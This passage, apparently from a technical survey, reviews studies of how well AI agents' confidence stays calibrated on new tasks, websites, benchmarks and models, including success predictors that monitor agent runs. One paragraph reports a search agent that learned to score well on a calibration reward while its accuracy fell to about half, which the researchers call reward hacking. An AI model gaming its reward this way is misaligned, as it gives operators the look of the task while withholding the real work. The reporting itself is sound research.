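Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and irrelevant results can share many words with the question. Finding any text may then make the model more confident in its answer.

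The experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Training also contributed much of the change. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, access to search raised confidence from 0.879 to 0.901, and training raised it further to 0.948.

A model can become more confident in its wrong answers without becoming worse calibrated overall. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528 on Natural Questions. Without search, the model was right 15.5% of the time. If it was about as confident in its right answers as in the wrong ones measured here, its calibration gap was about 0.72, and search narrowed the gap by raising accuracy much more than confidence. By the same estimate, giving the untrained model a code interpreter on AIME 2024, a mathematics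 competition, slightly widened the gap, from about 0.85 to 0.87, because its accuracy fell more than its confidence did.

Larger models also became more confident with search. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four commercial models on 783 factual questions, in experiments updated in August 2026. The questions were about events from before the models' training ended, so search was helpful but not essential. With search, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7% for GPT-5 and from 41.4% to 74.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Kale reports that search inflated the models' confidence and that calibration got worse for all of them. High accuracy limits the harm from inflated confidence, though. If GPT-5 had claimed certainty on every answer with search, its ECE would have been only 0.093, compared with 0.253 for Haiku.

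### From a local index to live search

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a variant of Damani and colleagues' calibration reward in which every correct answer receives a higher reward than any wrong one. They trained the agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a local search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The researchers first replaced the test questions with SimpleQA-verified, a checked set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, and kept the local search engine. They then kept those questions and switched to live web search. The second change is especially useful evidence because it altered the environment but not the tasks.

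The ECE and AUROC columns each give two figures, the first for an agent trained only to answer correctly and the second for the agent trained with the calibration reward. The other columns describe only the second agent. The last column gives the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate.

| Model | Questions and search | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier, base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
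| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions, local | 45.5% | 0.528 / 0.303 | 0.600 / 0.699 | 0.303 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimpleQA, local | 36.6% | 0.610 / 0.192 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.191 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimpleQA, live | 76.2% | 0.213 / 0.175 | 0.659 / 0.823 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions, local | 69.3% | 0.363 / 0.238 | 0.563 / 0.637 | 0.255 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA, local | 40.9% | 0.441 / 0.150 | 0.776 / 0.837 | 0.156 | 0.242 |
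| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA, live | 71.0% | 0.204 / 0.176 | 0.831 / 0.790 | 0.180 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-4B | Natural Questions, local | 45.5% | 0.452 / 0.272 | 0.634 / 0.724 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA, local | 41.8% | 0.287 / 0.106 | 0.874 / 0.929 | 0.106 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA, live | 85.0% | 0.140 / 0.034 | 0.825 / 0.765 | 0.073 | 0.128 |

The calibration-trained agents were better calibrated on SimpleQA than on the questions they had trained on, although calibration usually gets worse on unfamiliar questions. The agents without the calibration reward also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably on SimpleQA, so its right and wrong answers were probably easier to tell apart. On Natural Questions, the calibration-trained agents' Brier scores were worse than those from always predicting the base rate, even though the material was familiar.

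Live search made the task much easier, roughly doubling accuracy for the 3B and 4B models. The higher accuracy alone improved calibration in agents trained without the calibration reward. The 3B version's accuracy rose by 41 percentage points and its ECE fell by 0.40, as expected from an agent that stayed highly confident throughout. Calibration training therefore helped less. For the 3B model, it reduced ECE by 0.418 with the local search engine and by 0.038 with live search. With live search, the calibration reward also made ranking worse for two of the three models.

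The 4B model's results are better evidence that the training transferred. The difference between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so the model's average confidence was at most 0.53 with the local engine and at least 0.81 with live search. Its confidence rose when the retrieved evidence improved, although it had not been trained with live search. An agent that had only learned to state low confidence would have been badly underconfident with live search.

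Still, the trained agents may rarely express intermediate levels of confidence. For the 3B and 4B models, ECE and the Brier score are almost identical with the local search engine, as happens when nearly every confidence is close to 0 or 1. If so, raising or lowering the confidence threshold would barely change which answers an operator accepts.

Damani and colleagues' original reward produced even lower calibration errors, but it also reduced accuracy. The 3B agent's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, while its accuracy fell to 22.3%, about half that of an agent trained only for correctness. Under this reward, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one, so an agent that expects to fail gains little by trying. Xuan and colleagues regard the result as reward hacking, in which an agent learns to score well without doing the intended task.

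They also compared their agents with temperature scaling, which reduced the 3B agent's ECE on SimpleQA only from 0.610 to 0.583. The comparison is weak because they set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to data.

On mathematics with a code interpreter, calibration training reduced the 3B model's ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024. An interpreter returns an error when a program crashes, but not when the program runs and solves the wrong equation.

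### Long searches on the open web

BrowseComp, a test OpenAI released in 2025, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) had two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer these questions and state their confidence in each final answer. Both were far too confident. When the models stated 90% to 94% confidence, DeepSeek was right only 53% of the time, and gpt-oss was right less often.

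The confidences still separated good answers from bad ones. Accuracy was close to zero below a confidence of 70%, and above 95% it was more than double the overall rate, which was 30% for DeepSeek. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar split with three methods of asking agents for their confidence: the numbers were useful for ranking but consistently exceeded the success rate. (Some of the overconfidence in BrowseConf could come from the prompt, which told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find it.)

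Ou and colleagues used the ranking to decide when an agent should try again. The agent started over whenever its confidence was below a threshold, for up to ten attempts, and submitted its most confident answer if none reached the threshold. They chose the threshold using a separate dataset of search questions, then applied it to BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Majority vote of ten | Retry until confident | Average attempts with retries |
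| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | BrowseComp | 33.8% | 47.5% | 52.1% | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | BrowseComp-ZH | 38.0% | 50.5% | 51.6% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | BrowseComp | 29.5% | 36.7% | 41.3% | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | BrowseComp-ZH | 51.1% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 3.4 |

Retrying used far fewer attempts than a majority vote, and matched or beat it in three of the four cases and fell slightly short in the other. A threshold from one set of questions was therefore useful on two others, even in another language. The accuracy of answers above the threshold may still have differed between sets, because the method depends only on ranking.

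Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for 24 systems on 289 questions about the Chinese web in *BrowseComp-ZH*. They conclude that adding search increases calibration error, and say the original BrowseComp study also found this. In their example, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it. However, its accuracy fell by more, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell from about 82% to 73% with search, which was less than its drop in accuracy.

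The other systems do not support a general rule either. The nine search products had an average calibration error of 49%, compared with 67% for the fifteen models without search, but these were mostly different models, so the averages do not isolate the effect of search. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly and revises its queries, had the highest accuracy (42.9%) and a calibration error of 9%. Doubao's deep search product also searched repeatedly, but its error was 61%. The measurements are rough because the grading instructions for the models without search recorded a missing confidence as 100%.

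*K-BrowseComp* (2026) tests current models on the Korean web. Lee, Yoon and colleagues wrote 300 questions that depend on Korean sources, such as school examinations and television dramas, and limited each agent to ten searches per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% |
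| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6% |

Reported accuracy on the original BrowseComp is 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek lost more accuracy than GPT-5.5 on the Korean questions but was much better calibrated on them, so the drop in accuracy does not determine how overconfident a model becomes. Lee and colleagues give no calibration errors for the original test, so the change in calibration is unknown. The limit of ten searches may also explain some of the lost accuracy.

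Their review of failed runs suggests one way searching produces unwarranted confidence. An agent settles on a plausible candidate before checking all the conditions in the question, and its later searches only look for facts about that candidate. In one run, the task was to identify a television drama and then a song from its soundtrack. The agent started from the lyrics and settled on the wrong drama, and each later search added true information that supported the wrong answer. It returned a song that really was from that drama's soundtrack.

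The number of searches may be a useful warning sign, much as the step number was in ALFWorld. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches on questions it got right and 9.2 on those it got wrong. Kale found the same tendency on questions with a limit of two searches, where GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time without searching, 86% after one search and 65% after two. But the Korean model A.X-4.0 averaged fewer searches on its failures (1.4) than on its successes (2.4), apparently because it often gave up too early. An operator would therefore need to check whether more searches go with more errors or fewer for each model.

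### Websites and screens an agent has not seen

A search agent mostly reads, while an agent that operates a website or app also has to find the right control and know what it does. *Mind2Web*, a dataset of tasks on real websites, includes tests on sites left out of training. It measures whether the agent picks the right element and action, but not whether its confidence is accurate. No published study appears to have measured an agent's calibration on websites or apps left out of training.

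The closest experiments stay within one environment or dataset. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at each step how likely the whole run was to succeed. On recorded runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.462 to 0.850. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.799, so position in the run may account for much of the trained model's score. After controlling for both, its AUROC was still 0.811. In a separate experiment on live ALFWorld tasks, training reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12.

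For the recorded runs, Hathidara trained a separate version on each environment. The WebShop result therefore shows that an agent can learn to predict failure in a shop it has practised in, but this ability may not carry over to another shop. In ALFWorld, the trained agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell good attempts at a task from bad ones. Knowledge of which tasks are hard probably depends on the environment.

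The recorded runs also show that retraining an agent can make a confidence signal unreliable even when the environment stays the same. Before training, token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) predicted success better than stated confidence did in WebShop, ALFWorld and TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. Training made the model's token probabilities much more extreme. Ranking runs by low entropy then did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.430 on WebShop and 0.399 on TextWorld. A calibrator that relied on entropy would have needed refitting after training.

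For screen control, *SafeGround* (2026) addresses the narrower decision of where to click. It samples several click positions for the same instruction and measures how widely they scatter. The system clicks when the positions cluster on one button, and can hand the decision to a stronger model when they don't. The threshold for accepting a click comes with a statistical guarantee on the share of accepted clicks that are wrong, which the paper tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of screenshots paired with instructions. Such guarantees normally require new cases to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a redesigned app may not. Scatter also measures only uncertainty about location, so it can't reveal that a familiar button now does something new.

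## 2026: confidence predictors moved to new tasks, benchmarks and agents

An operator can use a separate predictor, rather than the agent's stated confidence, to estimate a run's chance of success from its trajectory. MICE did something similar for single tool calls, and its logistic version still performed well on unseen APIs from the same simulated dataset. In 2026, researchers tested predictors of whole runs under larger shifts, on other benchmarks and on agents not seen in training. Several predictors still ranked runs about as well as before, but their confidences were far from the actual success rates.

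### Forty-eight features of a run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start from the probabilities a language model gave to the tokens it wrote at each step. They condense these into 48 numbers per run:

- 19 describe how the probabilities change between steps, for example the largest drop.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how much the probabilities vary among the tokens within a step.
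- 5 describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

A logistic regression turns these features $x_1, \dots, x_{48}$ into a confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_j w_j x_j\right)}$$

A "reduced" version sets the weights of the less useful features to zero. The results below are for this version unless stated otherwise.

The formula shows why a calibrator can rank runs well but still give poorly calibrated confidences. The weights $w_j$ determine the order of the runs. The constant $b$ raises or lowers every confidence together without changing that order. Fitting chooses $b$ so that the average confidence roughly equals the success rate in the fitting data. On tasks with a different success rate, $b$ can be badly wrong even if the weights still rank runs equally well.

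In the main experiments, agents built on GPT-4.1 worked by writing Python code, which could call tools such as web search. Zhang and colleagues used up to 500 tasks from each of eight datasets. Most of these datasets appeared in earlier experiments. The new ones are StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated steps of reasoning; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and GAIA, whose general-assistant tasks often involve several tools. The agent framework and tools stayed the same, so moving a calibrator between datasets tests new tasks more than new environments.

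The table compares a calibrator fitted on another dataset with one fitted on the target dataset. The success rates are rough estimates, explained below.

| Fitted on → used on | Estimated success rates | ECE, moved / fitted there | AUROC, moved / fitted there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 80% → 70% | 0.070 / 0.082 | 0.732 / 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → StrategyQA | 80% → 85% | 0.064 / 0.055 | 0.681 / 0.665 |
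| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 85% → 85% | 0.028 / 0.055 | 0.689 / 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → MATH-500 | 85% → 90% | 0.081 / 0.048 | 0.792 / 0.816 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 80% → 40% | 0.304 / 0.102 | 0.629 / 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 85% → 10% | 0.504 / 0.031 | 0.645 / 0.644 |
| Humanity's Last Exam → MMLU-Pro | 10% → 85% | 0.690 / 0.059 | 0.696 / 0.749 |

The calibrator from SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one fitted on HotpotQA. The calibrator from MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam exactly as well as one fitted on that benchmark, but its ECE was 16 times as high. Both ranked those runs weakly, however, and the agent's raw token probabilities in the final step already gave an AUROC of 0.604.

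### How much a changed success rate explains

The scores themselves give an idea of how often the agent succeeded. If a predictor's confidences barely vary and $p$ is the success rate, then

$$\text{BS} \approx (\text{calibration gap})^2 + p(1-p)$$

When the calibrator was moved from Humanity's Last Exam to MMLU-Pro, its ECE was 0.690 and its Brier score was 0.602. Subtracting 0.690² from the Brier score leaves 0.126, which corresponds to a success rate of about 85%. In the other direction, the ECE was 0.504 and the Brier score was 0.349. The same subtraction leaves 0.095, which corresponds to a success rate of about 10%.

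Given these rates, average confidence must have been about 0.60 on Humanity's Last Exam, down from about 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. It fell by 25 percentage points while the success rate fell by 75. In the reverse move, average confidence rose only from about 0.10 to 0.16. Most of the calibration error therefore comes from confidences that stayed close to the old success rate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the calibrator failed on Humanity's Last Exam because runs on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions follow a different pattern from runs that end in an open answer. But MATH-500 also requires open answers, and the same calibrator had an ECE of only 0.081 there. The success rate seems a simpler explanation, since it was similar on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

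However, the move from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam changed more than the proportions of successes and failures, so it was not pure label shift. A calibrated predictor's average confidence is higher on successes than on failures by the resolution divided by the uncertainty, two terms from Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. On MMLU-Pro that difference was only about 0.1, so replacing most of the successes with failures would have lowered average confidence by about 0.08, leaving a calibration gap of about 0.67. The actual gap was about 0.50, so runs on Humanity's Last Exam must also have differed in ways that lowered confidence. AUROC also fell, from 0.749 to 0.645, whereas label shift alone would have left it unchanged.

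The change in success rate also doesn't determine the size of the calibration error. A calibrator fitted on HotpotQA, where the agent succeeded about 70% of the time, had an ECE of just 0.129 on Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked the runs there as well as the calibrator from MMLU-Pro did (both had an AUROC of 0.645), but it happened to use features that responded much more strongly to the harder tasks.

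A calibrator may transfer well between two datasets with one model and poorly with another. The calibrator moved from SimpleQA to MATH-500 had an ECE of 0.081 with GPT-4.1 and 0.476 with GPT-4o. Its ranking was better with GPT-4o (AUROC of 0.776 against 0.627), so someone who checked only AUROC would have preferred the case with far worse calibration.

Ranking can also fail to transfer. On GPQA, the calibrator from SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.706 for a local one.

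Good local calibration on Humanity's Last Exam is also less impressive than an ECE of 0.031 suggests. The local calibrator's Brier score was 0.090, barely better than the score of about 0.095 from always forecasting the success rate, so it had mainly learned that the agent nearly always fails. The grading adds some doubt. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. When only one answer in ten is right, marking even a few failures as successes would distort the measured success rate.

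### Training on seven datasets

Zhang and colleagues then fitted one general calibrator on all the datasets except GAIA and tested it on GAIA. The datasets used for fitting included tasks the agent almost always solved and tasks it almost always failed.

| Calibrator | ECE on GAIA | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw token probabilities, final step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Moved from factual questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
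| Moved from reasoning tasks | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| Fitted on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| Fitted on the seven other datasets | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The general calibrator's ECE was less than half that of calibrators trained on a single domain. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that their model judged unfamiliar mathematics problems better after training on four tasks instead of one.

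The general calibrator ranked runs less well than direct training and had a worse Brier score, so the two are closer than the ECE figures alone suggest. The same rough method as before puts the agent's success rate on GAIA at about 40%, and always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of about 0.24. The general calibrator's confidences were no more useful than that constant forecast, although an operator new to GAIA would not know the success rate in advance.

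The GAIA test is also small. Zhang and colleagues used only the benchmark's 165 validation tasks, so a calibrator fitted on GAIA had about 130 training examples in each round of testing. If 165 confidences fall evenly into ten bins, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated predictor an ECE of nearly 0.10. The difference between 0.118 and 0.142 is therefore weak evidence that training on other tasks is better than training on GAIA's own. The improvement over calibrators trained on a single domain is much larger, and so more trustworthy.

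### An agent that learned how often it fails

Hathidara trained the agent itself to state better confidences, using a squared-error reward like that of Damani and colleagues. The reward scored the confidence at every step against the outcome of the whole run, and included small terms for correct formatting and for how the confidences were spread.

In ALFWorld, training reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from learning the base rate. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its runs, but failed runs last longer, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Training lowered average confidence across all steps from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The trained versions had Brier scores from 0.044 to 0.054, and a constant forecast equal to each version's success rate across steps would score in the same range.

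The first three steps are more informative. About 20% of them belonged to successful runs, so always forecasting that base rate would score about 0.16. The table compares the untrained agent with two of the four trained versions. One earned a small extra reward for confidences near 0.5, and the other for confidences far from the average among attempts at the same task.

| Agent | Mean confidence, all steps | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | Brier score, first three steps |
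| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Extra reward for middling confidence | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.137 |
| Extra reward for spread | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.140 |

Both trained versions beat the constant forecast at the start of a run, so they had learned something beyond the overall success rate. The most confident tenth of early steps led to success 56% to 66% of the time across the four versions, up from 49% before training. A control agent rewarded only for formatting and task success showed no such gain.

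Which version is better calibrated depends on which steps are measured. The version rewarded for spread has less than half the ECE of the other over all steps, but more than twice as much in the first three, because its average confidence there is only 0.11. Choosing by ECE over all steps would therefore favor the agent that is worse calibrated early in a run, when stopping it would save the most.

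An agent that has learned to state low confidence in ALFWorld may be underconfident in an environment where it usually succeeds, as the calibrator from Humanity's Last Exam was on MMLU-Pro. Hathidara's experiments don't test whether confidence learned in one environment stays calibrated in another, because the agent trained again in TextWorld, the collection of text adventure games, before its test there. The paper calls this a "transfer", but it shows only that the training method can be used in another environment.

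Even as a test of the method, the results were mixed. Task success in TextWorld rose from 14.6% to 26.2% after training. At the first step, the agent's confidence became better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same game, with AUROC rising by 0.265, but this gain disappeared when Hathidara counted all steps. AUROC across all games and steps fell from 0.723 to 0.702, which could be chance. A control experiment could not separate the effect of the calibration reward from that of learning to write the confidence in the required format. On the live version of WebShop, the agent succeeded in 0.9% of runs before training and 1.6% after, too few successes to judge its confidence.

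### Familiar tasks and an unfamiliar agent

Operators often replace the model and keep the tasks. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined how this affects a predictor's calibration. It used 4,989 recorded runs from ten models that had each attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks taken from real software projects.

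After each step, the predictor uses one set of decision trees to estimate the chance that the run will succeed and another to estimate the chance that it will fail. Their inputs include the task description, the agent's actions and the feedback it received. The run stops as soon as either estimate reaches 0.95. If neither does, the run counts as undecided and is excluded from the calibration figures. Cao trained the predictor on nine models and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten.

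The predictor labeled 2,822 runs as successes or failures and left 2,167 undecided. Its success predictions were right 95% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.966. Its failure predictions were right only 85% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.961.

The predictor's calibration was much worse than average for one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It predicted that 235 of the agent's runs would succeed, but 51 of them failed. The calibration gap for these predictions was 0.186, compared with 0.019 for success predictions overall.

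A lower success rate might explain such a gap. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the success rate in training and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the new agent's, the standard correction for label shift turns a confidence $c$ into $c'$ by

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

In a logistic regression, this is the same as changing the constant $b$. For example, if the success rate falls from 70% to 50%, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.89. Cao computed the correction from the new agent's true outcomes, which an operator would not have, so it is useful for diagnosing the error but not for fixing it in practice.

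The correction reduced the overall gap for failure predictions from 0.106 to 0.042, so different success rates accounted for most of it. It reduced GPT-5 mini's gap only from 0.186 to 0.142. (It could not be applied to Gemini 3 Pro. Every run by that model in the test data counted as a success, which makes the new odds infinite, and all 25 of the predictor's failure predictions for it were wrong.)

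Two agents might also show different errors because their predictors were trained differently. To rule this out, Cao trained one predictor for each of the 45 pairs of agents, leaving both agents out of the training data, and tested it on both. After correction, the median difference between the two agents' gaps was 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions. Both were below 0.05, the threshold Cao had set in advance for broad differences between agents.

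That criterion could easily miss a problem with a single agent. GPT-5 mini appears in only 9 of the 45 pairs, so the median would stay small even if this agent differed greatly from all the others. Cao therefore also looked at each agent separately and found two errors that met preset criteria for persistence:

| | GPT-5 mini, predicted successes | Claude Opus 4.6, predicted failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
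| Gap before correction | 0.186 | 0.111 |
| Gap after correction | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| Median corrected gap with two agents left out | 0.138 | 0.111 |
| 95% interval for that median | 0.117 to 0.159 | 0.051 to 0.149 |
| Predictions on TerminalBench | 0 | 45 |
| Corrected gap on TerminalBench | none | 0.062 |

Each error kept its sign whichever other agent Cao left out. These repetitions reuse the same runs by the same agent, so they show that the error doesn't depend on the training data, but they are not nine independent confirmations. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 did not help with GPT-5 mini, whose corrected gap grew from 0.113 to 0.170.

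Cao did not establish a cause. One possibility is a form of concept shift, in which the same visible signs indicate a different chance of success for different agents. For instance, when the last tests in a run pass, the patch may usually be correct if one model wrote it, but less often if another did. Adjusting for the overall success rate can't correct this, because the adjustment doesn't depend on what happened in the run.

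The experiment also doesn't show how well the predictor would work on new tasks. The other nine models had attempted the same 500 tasks, and the predictor received the task descriptions. It could therefore have learned which tasks are hard, and that knowledge would still apply when only the agent changed.

Cao looked for the same two errors in 15,889 runs by 29 models on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench, a benchmark where agents work at a computer's command line. Cao again trained the predictor on every model except the one being tested. The aim was to check whether the errors recur elsewhere, not to test the SWE-bench predictor on a new benchmark.

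The success estimate for GPT-5 mini never reached the threshold, even when Cao lowered the threshold to 0.90, so there is no evidence about its calibration in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected gap of 0.062 had the same sign as before, but with 45 predictions its interval ran from −0.109 to 0.256. Among the 27 models with at least 20 failure predictions, the median absolute gap was 0.010, so failure predictions in this setting were usually well calibrated for an unfamiliar agent. Only one model had enough success predictions to measure, so a predictor that is safe because it almost never makes such predictions would look the same as one that transfers well.

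### Ranking another model's runs

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a failure predictor fitted on one model's runs can rank another model's runs. They first reduced each run to a sequence of activities, such as the names of the tools the agent called. They then built a finite-state machine from many runs. This is a diagram whose states are the activities and whose arrows show which activity can follow which. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs the code, both searches lead to the same state, so the diagram contains a loop between searching and editing.

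Decision trees predict failure from features of a run's path through this diagram, such as how often it visits each state, how many errors occur there and how unusual its transitions are. Cho and colleagues applied the method to τ²-bench, the customer service test, with runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on the model whose runs it was trained on and on the other three.

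| Customer service tasks | Same model | Different model | Range over pairs of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Average | 0.877 | 0.786 | |

On average, the predictors kept most of their ranking ability, but some came close to failing. On the airline and retail tasks, moving a predictor from o4-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the weakest results, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

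Cho and colleagues argue that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does. They found that one diagram built from all four models' runs could reproduce the runs of each, which is partly expected because the diagram already contains transitions from every model. In a stricter test, a diagram built from one model's runs could replay, on average, between 96% and 99% of each run by another model. This suggests that the models follow similar paths, which helps explain why the ranking carried over.

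The transfer experiment measured only ranking, so it does not show whether the confidences would be too high or too low for a new model. All four models also attempted the same tasks, as in Cao's experiment, so the predictors may have given hard tasks lower confidence than easy ones without detecting much about individual runs.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the ranking comes from task difficulty. It uses collections of repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task to compare successful attempts with failed ones.

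In their example, an agent attempts two SWE-bench tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the run and gives every attempt its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, as its confidence. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the failure is higher in one. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it can't identify which attempts at a task will fail.

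In general, if $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts by the same agent at the same task, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{other pairs}}$$

In the two-task example, $w$ is 18%, but it was below 0.07% in the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. An AUROC computed over all runs in such a collection therefore barely measures whether a predictor can distinguish between two attempts at the same task.

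The next table covers about 80,000 runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, with three versions of the Llama 3 model. The predictor used the text and statistics of the run up to a given turn, and its training data did not include the test tasks.

| Information used | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same agent and task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
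| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| The task's failure rate, no part of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The ability to distinguish attempts at the same task grew as the run went on, although the later rows cover fewer runs because many had already ended. In another large collection of coding runs, it did not grow. Across 67,000 runs with a single model, AUROC for attempts at the same task stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, while AUROC for all runs was between 0.66 and 0.67.

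A task's difficulty is much easier to learn from earlier attempts than to judge from its description. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used only the problem text and the name of the software project, on tasks left out of training, AUROC for all runs was 0.598 in the SWE-agent collection and 0.616 in the other. So the high figure in the last row of the table depends mostly on a record of earlier attempts at the same task, which an operator doesn't have when first moving an agent to a new environment.

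Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each τ²-bench run by the failure rate of the same agent's other attempts at the same task. The median AUROC was 0.855 across 18 combinations of task group, model and agent settings. That is higher than the 0.786 Cho and colleagues obtained when they moved predictors between models, though the two figures cover somewhat different runs. Predictors that only recognised hard tasks could have ranked runs as well as those of Cho and colleagues did.

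Task history affects the accuracy of confidence scores as well as their ranking. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared three predictors on LiveClawBench, which covers 17 models and ten subject areas. One predictor used the results of the agent's other attempts at the same task, one used the current run, and one used both.

| Information used | Brier score | AUROC, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
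| Other attempts at the task | 0.103 | 0.894 |
| Current run | 0.211 | 0.726 |
| Both | 0.103 | 0.923 |

Always forecasting the base rate would give a Brier score of about 0.24. Forecasts based on the current run alone were modestly better, and combining the current run with the task's history gave the same score as using the history alone. On a new task, an operator would have only the current run, the weaker of the two sources, until the agent had made several attempts.

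Knowing which tasks are hard is enough to choose which ones to give to an agent or which results to review first, but stopping a run that is going badly requires telling it apart from other attempts at the same task. In simulations with a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The monitors they tested early in a run, including a reconstruction of Cho and colleagues' method, had within-task AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

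## Correcting and using an agent's confidence in a new environment

How far an operator can correct an agent's confidence in a new environment depends on the available data. The operator may have unlabelled runs from the new environment, labelled runs from several older ones, or a few labelled runs from the new one.

### Reweighting old runs

Suppose the operator has recorded runs on a new site, but nobody has checked which ones succeeded. Under covariate shift the old labelled runs are still informative, though they come in the wrong proportions. The operator can fix the proportions by giving each old run the weight

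$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common the input $x$ was in the old data and $q(x)$ is how common it is now.

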